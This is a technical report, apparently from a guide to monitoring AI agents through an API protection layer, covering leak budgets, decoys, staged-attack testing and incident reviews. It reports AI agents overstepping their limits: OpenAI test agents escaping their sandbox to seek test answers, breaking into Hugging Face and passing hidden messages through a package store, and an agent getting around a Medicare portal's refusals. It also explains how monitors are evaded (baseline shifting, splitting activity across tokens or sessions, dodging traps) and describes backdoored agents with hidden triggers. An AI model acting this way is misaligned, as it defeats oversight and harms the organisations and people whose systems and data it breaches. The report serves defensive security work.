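*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tests a running total on a related problem, in which an agent leaks a password or API key piece by piece over a conversation. The monitor estimates how much each reply reveals and intervenes when the total approaches a set limit. On 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, it detected 90% of the leaks and blocked no harmless conversations. Three detectors that judged each turn separately caught between 0% and 12% of the leaks. The difference is large, although the test was small and used the researchers' own conversations.

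The monitor missed conversations in which the attack came early and ended before the total reached the budget. Chauhan and Revankar add that unless the system stores the total, an attacker could reset it by starting a new session. The shop should therefore attach its running totals to the agent's lasting identity, not to a session or token. A smaller budget would catch shorter leaks but might block more legitimate conversations.

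### Gradual shifting of the baseline

An attacker can also move the baseline gradually. If the layer uses a moving average that gives half its weight to the last 14 working hours, and the attacker has the agent read 2% more records each day, the average rises too. After 35 days the agent reads twice as many records, but no hour has been far above the recent average at the time. This resembles contaminating the learning period, except that the attack starts after the original baseline is complete.

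Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) warned in *Antidote* that a detector which learns normal behaviour from training data gives adversaries a reason to manipulate that data. They tested such attacks on one kind of network anomaly detector and developed a defence for it. Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a detector that keeps learning as traffic arrives in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They proved that an unconstrained attacker can shift it effectively, but that suitable external constraints strictly limit the attacker's gain. The constraints they examined include caps on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the false positive rate.

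These bounds apply to one type of detector, but the shop could use the same principle and require a person to approve any refit that raises a limit by more than 10%. Twelve monthly increases of 10% would need no approval and would more than triple the limit, so the shop should also compare each new baseline with the first one it approved and look for an explanation if they differ greatly.

Approving changes to the limits takes extra work whenever the business grows. If the shop doubles its customers in a year, someone must approve several increases to its hourly limits, and a hurried reviewer may approve an increase that includes attack traffic. Limits per task hardly need to change with demand, so the shop can leave them fixed and adjust only the hourly ones.

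### Activity spread over several identities

Suppose a larger retailer runs ten agents like this one, and a thief with all ten tokens reads four extra records an hour through each. The thief takes 40 records an hour, but no single agent looks unusual.

Adding up all the agents' records may not reveal the extra ones, because the agents serve the same customers and so are busy at the same times. If shared demand varies by 25%, a total of 400 records has a standard deviation of about 100, and 40 extra records are only 0.4 standard deviations above normal. If the agents' traffic varied independently and followed a Poisson distribution, the same 40 records would be two standard deviations above normal, compared with 0.6 for each agent's share alone. The retailer would do better to compare total records with total conversations, as for slow extraction.

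Pooling also requires collecting every agent's counts in one place, and the resulting alert doesn't show which tokens the thief has. Staff may have to slow down or stop all ten agents while they investigate. The retailer can sometimes narrow the search by checking whether the unexplained requests share a network or a TLS fingerprint.

An attacker can also split an attack across many sessions, each of which can look like legitimate work. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example in which one session lists files, another reads a configuration, a third summarises the credentials in it and a fourth sends out a report. Azarafrooz built a benchmark with 26 types of attack and compared three ways of using a language model as the detector. The version that judged one session at a time lost about half its recall on attacks that were visible only across sessions. So did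 the version that read the whole log at once, even though the log easily fitted within the model's input limit. Only the version that kept a shortlist of the 50 most suspicious fragments maintained its recall.

Each of the benchmark's two parts has only 54 scenarios, and the tests used models from one family, so the ranking could change. The shop could still copy the shortlist easily by keeping the highest-scoring tasks for several weeks, including those below the alert threshold, and reviewing them together. This would require it to retain more customer data. Having a language model review the shortlist would also add a risk. Azarafrooz notes that harmless-looking messages from separate sessions can combine into an injected instruction when a model reads them together.

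### Misuse of ordinary calls

An agent that issues refunds every day can issue a fraudulent one without departing from its baseline. Wagner and Soto observed that almost all detectors at the time ignored a call's arguments, so a harmful call could look the same as an ordinary one. Reading the arguments doesn't guarantee detection either. Zavrak's content detector missed most attacks that changed only arguments.

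The shop can instead check the transaction against its own records. For example, the refund API could require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount doesn't exceed the price, and that the money returns to the original payment method. These rules need no baseline and apply whether or not the agent is compromised. They also block some legitimate requests, such as a return from someone who received the order as a gift, so staff must handle those exceptions.

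A dishonest customer can still persuade the agent to refund a parcel that did arrive, without breaking any rule. The shop could require a person to approve refunds above $100, which would add eight reviews a day if those make up 5% of the agent's 160 daily refunds. Smaller frauds would still get through, and the shop might find them only later, from stock records or repeated claims on one account.

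### Routes the layer does not inspect

Once the agent has data, it can send the data out through a connection that doesn't cross the layer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which researchers trained three language models to respond to hidden triggers. When a trigger appeared, the agent looked up stored information about the user and sent it out inside what looked like a request for search results. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. The data was synthetic and the tools were sandboxed, so the experiment shows that the attack is feasible but not that it is common. The agent also had to be able to contact a server the attacker controlled, which the paper calls a realistic but avoidable design choice.

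A destination allowlist limits which servers a compromised agent can contact. The operator lists the permitted servers, and the outgoing gateway or firewall blocks connections to any others. An order-support agent, for example, might need only the shop's APIs and its model provider. The operator has to keep the list current, because the agent stops working if a supplier moves to an address that isn't on it. An agent that browses the web for its work can't be restricted to a short list.

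Blocking every other route is hard. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test laboratory on Google Cloud where the network settings didn't reliably stop a monitoring program from reaching the outside. The program could still query public DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses, and blocking those queries required a separate rule on the host machine. A compromised agent can also send stolen data to an allowed destination. For example, a shop's agent has to reply to customers, and one of them may be the attacker.

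The protection layer can still count the customer data that the agent reads through the shop's APIs. This count can reveal a theft even when the layer can't detect the data leaving, unless the data was already on the agent's machine.

### Limits that do not adapt

A fixed limit doesn't learn, so an attacker can't shift it by changing the traffic. It also limits the loss from an attack that nobody detects, but it is useful only if it is close to what the agent needs. Suppose the shop sets a limit of 15,000 customer records for 30 days, slightly above the normal 14,400. The thief who takes four an hour would reach it on day 29, after stealing more than 1,300 records.

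A budget tied to conversations is much tighter. The shop could allow one customer per conversation, plus five extra customers a day for legitimate exceptions. The agent normally needs 1.4 extra a day, and if these occur independently, it will need more than five on about one day a year.

| Fixed limit | Example for the order-support agent | What an attacker can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
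| Record budget | One customer per conversation, plus five extra a day | Take up to 150 extra records in 30 days | An occasional customer waits for staff |
| Destination allowlist | The shop's APIs and the model provider | Send data through an allowed destination or a chat reply | Staff must update the list when suppliers change |
| Narrow permissions | No payment data, and only the logged-in customer's records | Misuse the data and actions that remain | Staff handle unusual requests, and developers maintain more detailed rules |

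The API or protection layer must enforce the first and third limits, because an attacker who controls the agent's software can remove any limit set there. Fixed limits suit the order-support agent because its job is narrow and stable. For an agent whose work changes every week, people would either adjust the limits constantly or set them so high that they offered little protection.

### AgentShield's traps

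A trap is a fake tool, credential or record that legitimate work never needs. Any use of it is suspicious, however slowly or quietly it happens, so a trap doesn't depend on a baseline. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested this idea on agents that attackers had targeted with injected instructions. The system checks each tool call before it runs and has three layers:

- Three fake tools sit beside the real ones in the agent's tool list. Their names, such as *export_all_user_data*, are deliberately suspicious so that a healthy agent won't use them by accident.
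- Five fake credentials, including an API key and an administrator's password, sit in the agent's environment. The system looks for them in outgoing calls.
- An allowlist restricts the values in real calls. For example, a bank transfer may go only to a known account.

The researchers used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Abbasi and colleagues' metadata detectors had failed. They ran 512 attacks on each of four models, in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. AgentShield raised an alarm in 26% to 37% of runs. In most of the other runs, the model ignored the injected instruction and the attack failed, so the researchers also report recall on successful attacks, which was 90.7% for GPT-4o-mini (117 of 129) and 100% for GPT-5-mini (125 of 125). They don't report this recall for the two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, because too few attacks succeeded.

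These recall figures need some caution because the paper's counts of successful attacks don't agree. In a separate comparison, it reports that in 512 runs without a defence, GPT-5-mini carried out none of the attacks and GPT-4o-mini carried out 10%, or about 51, so it is unclear what counts as a success in the figures of 125 and 129.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs with GPT-4o-mini. Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true rate could be as high as 0.79%, which would mean almost four false alarms a day for the order-support agent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the 485 runs were five repetitions of 97 tasks.

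The decoys also contributed less than the system's description suggests. According to the paper's table, the allowlist fired 458 times across the four models and the fake tools fired 82 times. The fake credentials didn't fire in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files that held them. The results are better evidence for checking arguments against an allowlist than for decoys.

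### Attacks designed to avoid the traps

Rassul and Rashid then wrote 48 attacks for an attacker who knew about the defence. In some, the attacker knew only that a defence existed. In others, the attacker used the names of the fake tools or had full knowledge of all three layers. They ran each attack in three languages, three times on each model.

| Model | Successful attacks | Detected | Undetected |
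|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The seven undetected attacks exploited two gaps in the allowlist. It didn't recognise account numbers with added spaces, and it didn't check one of the fields an agent could fill in. Both are easy to fix, but a real deployment would probably have other gaps.

Agents called the fake tools 87 times across all the adaptive attacks. The researchers report that agents made these calls despite warnings that the tools were traps, but some of the attacks asked for a fake tool by name, so the total doesn't measure how often an agent ignored a warning.

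Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that AgentShield can't detect a mimicry attack that uses only real tools, allowed values and approved recipients, such as an email to an approved contact.

The traps also supply labelled attacks, which the shop otherwise lacks. The researchers trained a classifier on the behaviour of agents that had called a fake tool, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.990 on models that weren't in its training data. They tested it only on compromises that had triggered a trap, so its recall on other compromises is unknown.

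### Decoys at the API layer

The shop could place similar decoys behind its protection layer. The layer would need one exact rule for each decoy, with no learning period. An agent hijacked by an injected instruction can usually call only the tools on its list, so a fake export endpoint must be on that list to catch it. A thief with a stolen token may never see the list, so the endpoint must also appear in the API's documentation.

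Ghifiardi tested decoys at an API gateway against small language models acting as attackers. In an early trial, a model ignored the decoys because the API also had a real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working key. The model took the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model, 20 under each of three conditions.

| What the debugging page returned | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the gateway cut off the attacker |
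|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An error, because the page was closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the page prevented the theft, and the fake key added only detection. Detection is still valuable because an attacker who gets an error may look for another weakness. The result also suggests placing decoys where an attacker is likely to look, because an attacker with a working route has no reason to explore.

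Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but fetched the fake one, used it and lost access. This was a single case with a small model, but it contradicts the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. Ghifiardi recommends an easily reversed response, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiment.

Fake customer records may suit the shop better than fake endpoints. *Honeytoken* is the general term for planted data of this kind, and *PHANTOM* (2026) lists dummy database records among its four original forms, along with fake accounts, files and credentials. Suppose 500 of the shop's 50,000 customer records are fake. No real customer will ever ask about them, so the order-support agent shouldn't read one in normal work. If a thief reads *n* records at random, the chance of reading at least one fake is

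$$1-0.99^{\,n}.$$

The chance of at least one alert is 26% for 30 stolen records, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. It depends on the total number of records taken, so the thief can't lower it by going slowly or using ten tokens. At four records an hour, the first alert would come after about 25 working hours on average, and busy weeks wouldn't cause false alarms.

The fakes have drawbacks. The shop has to keep them out of mailings and sales figures, and a backfill or a developer's test may read them legitimately. They also can't protect a particular customer whose record an attacker wants. The calculation no longer holds if an attacker can recognise the fakes. Chauhan and Revankar make the same point about fake credentials, which an attacker can avoid if some clue shows which credential a real tool uses. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can also recognise and avoid honeypots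 (entire decoy systems).

Neither study tested the shop's situation. Rassul and Rashid tested hijacked agents but put the traps inside the agent's software, and left an MCP proxy version for future work. Ghifiardi put decoys at a gateway but tested agents that were attackers from the start, using models of at most 9.7 billion parameters. Neither study measured how often an agent with hundreds of varied daily tasks would touch a decoy by mistake, or whether a fake tool in its list would make it worse at its job. The shop could measure both by logging decoy calls for a few weeks before letting them trigger a block.

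## Testing the monitor with staged attacks and past incidents

The shop's limits, scores and decoys depend on assumptions about how attackers behave and how quickly staff respond. The shop can check many of these assumptions by attacking a copy of its own system and measuring the results. Past incidents are a useful second check because nobody designed them to suit a particular monitor.

### A test procedure

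1. Build a copy of the agent, its APIs and the protection layer, with the same software versions and limits as the live system. Fill it with invented customers whose order histories vary as much as real ones. Give it separate credentials, and let it connect to nothing outside except the model provider.
2. Replay at least 14 days of normal traffic that played no part in fitting the baseline, preferably including a sale and a release. Count the alerts.
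3. Stage each kind of compromise at several speeds and times of day while normal traffic continues.
4. Keep each attack running until the API refuses it. Record the times of the first malicious request, the first alert and the last record obtained.
5. Stage harmless disturbances too, such as a retry loop, a new agent version and a backfill.
6. Ask someone who didn't set the thresholds to design a final set of attacks, and run it once.

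By the time the shop replays the traffic, the recorded tokens will have expired, so the copy has to issue new ones. Each real customer number must always map to the same invented customer. The replay must also keep the original timing, because squeezing 14 days into an hour would trip every rate limit. A monitor that reads the time from the log can run faster than real time, but one that uses the system clock needs the full 14 days. If the log holds only derived facts, the shop can feed them straight into the scoring program, but this doesn't test whether the layer labels responses correctly.

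The staged attacks should use tasks that the detector hasn't trained on.

| Staged compromise | Variations | What should raise the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Read two, eight or thirty other customers' records; request payment data; refund the wrong order | Extra customers in one task; a new data category; for the refund, a check on who owns the order |
| Stolen token | From another country; from the same cloud region with the same library; at 3 a.m.; at 400 records an hour or four | Two clients on one token; calls outside working hours; customer records that no conversation explains |
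| Tampered tool | Make extra API calls with the agent's credential; upload a file to a collection server inside the test network | API calls missing from the outgoing gateway's log; for the upload, nothing at the protection layer |
| Shifted baseline | Read 2% more records each day | A large difference from the first approved baseline |

The test should include both the wrong refund, which the baseline will probably miss, and the upload, which the layer can't record. Leaving out attacks the monitor can't detect would inflate its recall. The shop should also report recall for each variation separately. If most of the staged attacks were thirty-record thefts, the monitor could miss every slow attack and still have good average recall.

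Attacks that rely on injected instructions are hard to stage because the model often ignores the instructions. If the agent ignores 80 of 100 injections, the monitor has only 20 attacks to detect, and its recall is the fraction of those 20 that it catches. The shop can get more attacks by replacing the model with a script that makes the calls a hijacked agent would make. The script makes the same calls every time, but a real hijacked agent may retry or misunderstand its instructions, so it makes sense to test with both.

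Small tests give imprecise results. If the monitor detects 18 of 20 attacks, its measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could be from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, the monitor must detect 29 out of 29 attacks, or 45 out of 46. These attacks need to vary in wording, customer and timing, because 29 runs of the same attack are too similar to count as 29 tests.

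### From minutes to lost records

If a thief reads *r* records an hour, the loss is

$$\text{records lost}=r\,(t_d+t_c),$$

where *t_d* is the time from the first malicious request to the alert, and *t_c* is the time from the alert to containment. Suppose a thief reads 400 customer records an hour, the monitor raises an alert after 15 minutes, and staff revoke the token 10 minutes later. The loss is 400 × 25/60, or about 167 records, of which 100 go before the alert and 67 after it. (If the 400 include the 40 that the genuine agent reads each hour, the thief's share is 150.)

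| Theft | Time to alert | Time to containment | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 records an hour | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 167 |
| 400 an hour, with a limit on customers per ten minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 80 |
| The same, with automatic revocation | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 20 |
| Four an hour, detected by a CUSUM in realistic traffic | 55 working hours | 10 minutes | About 220 |
| One export of all 50,000 customers that takes three minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 50,000 |

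The number of records lost is a better measure than time to detection because it puts fast and slow thefts on one scale. A 55-hour delay means losing only slightly more records than a 25-minute one if the thief is slow enough. For the export, even an alert after one minute is useless unless the protection layer can stop the job.

Both times are easy to underestimate. An alert waiting in a queue hasn't started any response, so *t_d* should end when a person sees the alert or the layer acts on it. Containment time should end at the thief's last successful request, even if someone revoked the token earlier. If the API keeps accepting the revoked token for another 45 minutes, the thief gets 300 more records. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to have a way to interrupt or halt their agents, and a staged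 attack is a good opportunity to test it.

### Acceptance criteria

An auditor or business customer can't judge the monitor from a recall figure alone. The shop should publish its criteria before the test and let the auditor or customer choose some of the attacks. Staff should not be told when the attacks will run. The numbers below suit the order-support agent. An organisation with more to lose from each exposed record would choose stricter ones.

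| Criterion | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The layer's log contains all of 60 API calls chosen at random from the outgoing gateway's log |
| Recall | For each attack the shop claims to detect, no misses in 29 varied runs, or one in 46 |
| False alarms | No more than 19 in 14 days of replayed normal traffic |
| Loss | No more than 200 customer records in any staged theft, fast or slow |
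| Escalation | A serious alert reaches the person on duty within five minutes, including on a weekend night |
| Known gaps | A written list of the attacks the monitor misses, with another control for each |
| Repetition | The same test after every major release, with old results kept for comparison |

If the monitor raises 19 false alarms in 14 days, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below two a day, assuming the alarms are independent. Two alarms take about 20 minutes to review. The shop expects about ten false alarms in 14 days at its threshold of 4 points, so the monitor should pass comfortably.

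Automatic revocation needs a longer test because a mistake does more harm. The shop can tolerate about 22 false revocations a year. It would need about 50 days of normal traffic with no false revocations to show that the true rate is below this.

The limit on losses would rule out some otherwise reasonable designs. A CUSUM alone would usually fail against the slow thief, but comparing customer records with conversations should pass. If the token permits a full export, no monitor that only raises alerts can pass, so the API has to reject that request.

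### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, a thief used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent that Salesloft provides for other companies' websites. The tokens gave access to those companies' accounts on Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer records and support cases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that the thief exported large volumes of data from 8 August to at least 18 August, mainly to search it for passwords and access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected. The thief needed only Drift's credentials, not its language model, so this was token theft rather than the hijacking of an agent.

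Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a detailed log of the thief's activity in its Salesforce account.

| Time (UTC) | What the thief did | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in from an Amazon cloud address and listed the account's object types | A new client and a new kind of request |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases, then ran a broad query on them | Wide field selection and a large response |
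| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, read user details and looked up the API's limits | New data categories and endpoints |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | A request for the size of the whole dataset |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Logged in from a DigitalOcean address and started a bulk export, which took just over three minutes | A change of network and an export |
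| 17 August, 11:15 | Deleted the export job | An attempt to remove evidence |

Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

The call rate would have been almost useless as a sign, because Cloudflare's log lists fewer than 20 requests over five days. An alert on export volume would have fired, but if it had taken 15 minutes, the thief would already have had the data for more than 11 minutes. The earlier signs were more valuable because they left four and a half days to act. Checking requests against a list of Drift's normal calls might have flagged the thief's first request, one second after the login. But Cloudflare doesn't describe Drift's normal traffic, and an integration may legitimately list object types when it starts. The queries for user details and API limits look harder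 to explain as normal traffic. Cloudflare believes the thief checked the limits to stay under them and avoid detection.

The client software also changed. Both investigations list names such as *Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0* and two Python libraries, which a monitor could have compared with Drift's usual client. Of the 20 network addresses that Larsen and colleagues list, 18 belong to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. But the addresses in Cloudflare's log are the other two, from Amazon and DigitalOcean, so a rule that flagged only Tor addresses would have missed this theft. If Drift itself ran on Amazon's cloud, the Amazon address might have looked ordinary.

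A protection layer in front of Cloudflare's own APIs couldn't have recorded the theft, because the thief called Salesforce directly. Salesforce could have blocked the requests as they arrived, but Cloudflare could only have checked the logs Salesforce provided. Larsen and colleagues recommend reviewing Salesforce's event logs, which record the queries clients run. Cloudflare says logs of traffic between two outside services can be hard to capture but considers them essential. The thief tried to cover up the theft by deleting the export job, which hid the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

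The stolen cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, all of which Cloudflare replaced. A label such as "support case" would have greatly understated the text's sensitivity, so free-text fields should probably have a high sensitivity weight even when developers intend them for routine correspondence.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The incident is useful evidence about what happens between a detection and a response, but it doesn't test how well a WAAP layer detects a compromised agent, because it was mainly a server intrusion.

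Extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe how the agents abused the program that processes datasets, first to read files on Hugging Face's machines, including passwords and other secrets, and then to run their own code. A protection layer might have recorded the malicious dataset settings as they arrived, but it couldn't have recorded most of what came next, when the agents used stolen credentials to move between internal systems.

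noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that an allowlist checked the web addresses in a dataset's settings but not the paths of local files. The agents supplied a local path. A strict rule could have rejected it with no baseline at all, so this belongs with the argument checks that stop a refund to the wrong order.

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face's own monitors could not have recorded nearly that many requests. The total comes largely from the agents' logs on an outside machine, and 3,779 of the actions date from 9 July, when the agents were escaping from OpenAI's environment and setting up their communications.

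Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security signals, and that a correlation between several of them exposed the attack. But the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. They carried out 7,677 actions, 44% of the total, on Saturday 11 July.

Accounts of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's later technical timeline, disagree about the delay. According to noze, several security systems produced signals, but nothing connected them in time and their severity stayed too low. TechTrenches reports that the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the team on call. The company's first disclosure supports TechTrenches's claim that the signals were connected, but doesn't give the time. The escalation failed in either case, and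 Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

A delay like this could ruin the shop's results even with a perfect detector. At 400 records an hour, the shop would lose 24,000 records in two and a half days, covering almost half of its customers. Some of the staged attacks should therefore run on a weekend.

The security training organisation SANS notes that the early probes each looked too minor to escalate. The shop could add up low scores for each identity over several days, much as a CUSUM adds up small increases in volume. It would then need to retest the false alarm rate, because a busy agent also collects many low scores.

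Other signs were probably stronger. noze reports that the agents used a key intended for build automation to reach 181 devices on the internal network. If that key normally contacted only a few, counting distinct destinations would have revealed the change. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends monitoring machine identities for unusual behaviour. Inspecting the content of the traffic would have been less reliable because the agents encoded it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets until investigators reproduced the encoding.

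OpenAI could have noticed sooner from its agents' outgoing traffic. The agents had permission to use Artifactory, a store for software packages. According to OpenAI's incident report, they were already exchanging messages through it in May and caused an outage there in early July. Agents normally download packages from such a store, so a baseline that separated reads from writes might have flagged the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

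The agents in this incident escaped through the package store, one of the few outside connections their test environment allowed, so the shop should check every permitted connection in its copy before the test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, the models' safety filters blocked the logs, and the company had to use GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. The shop should put real attack commands in a few staged alerts to check that its reviewing model will process them.

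### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the portal's blocks after some of its requests were refused.

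Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's later description of the access. The agent found that it could run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had read patient records.

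OpenAI detected the access almost two months later, while reviewing its agents' past test and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for security reports, where staff first saw it about 35 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

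A baseline for this agent couldn't have helped the portal, because the agent had no known history there. In the formula for new agents, *n* is zero, so the estimate is the average for similar clients, which for a public website means the average visitor. Legitimate visitors vary widely, from someone looking up a single figure to a researcher's program downloading every table, so many requests from an unfamiliar client aren't strong evidence of an attack.

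The portal could still have had a baseline for each page. A reporting page normally returns statistics, so a response containing program settings or a list of files would be a new category of data for that page, whoever requested it. A new file on the server should also have raised an alert if the page had no reason to create one. Several refused requests followed by a successful one from the same client would have been weaker evidence, since people often correct a mistaken request.

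A web application firewall might have caught the attack sooner by recognising the instructions themselves. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* notes that the precise technical mechanism wasn't public at the time, so it is hard to judge whether a standard signature would have matched. The best remedy was to fix the flaw, because a public reporting page should never carry out a visitor's instructions.

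Services Australia and Cloudflare both learned of their incidents from outside, so how quickly an organisation contains an attack also depends on how it handles warnings. The shop could test this by sending a realistic report about its agent to its public security address on a Friday evening. If nobody opens it until Monday morning, a thief reading 400 records an hour would have taken about 24,000 by then.

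### Vendors' tests of their own products

At least two security vendors have assessed their products against the Hugging Face attack. Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* models the attack against the company's platform and scores the result. Elastic maps its detection rules to the stages of the attack. These exercises may help existing customers find missing rules, but they are not independent tests and do not measure how well a WAAP product detects a compromised agent.

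A vendor that tests its rules against a published attack already knows what to look for, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would catch an unfamiliar attack. It also doesn't show how often they would flag normal traffic. A buyer could get better evidence by freezing the product's settings, then asking an outside tester to run unfamiliar attacks amid several weeks of the buyer's own normal traffic. The vendor should receive the attack logs only after the tester has counted the detections, false alarms and lost records.
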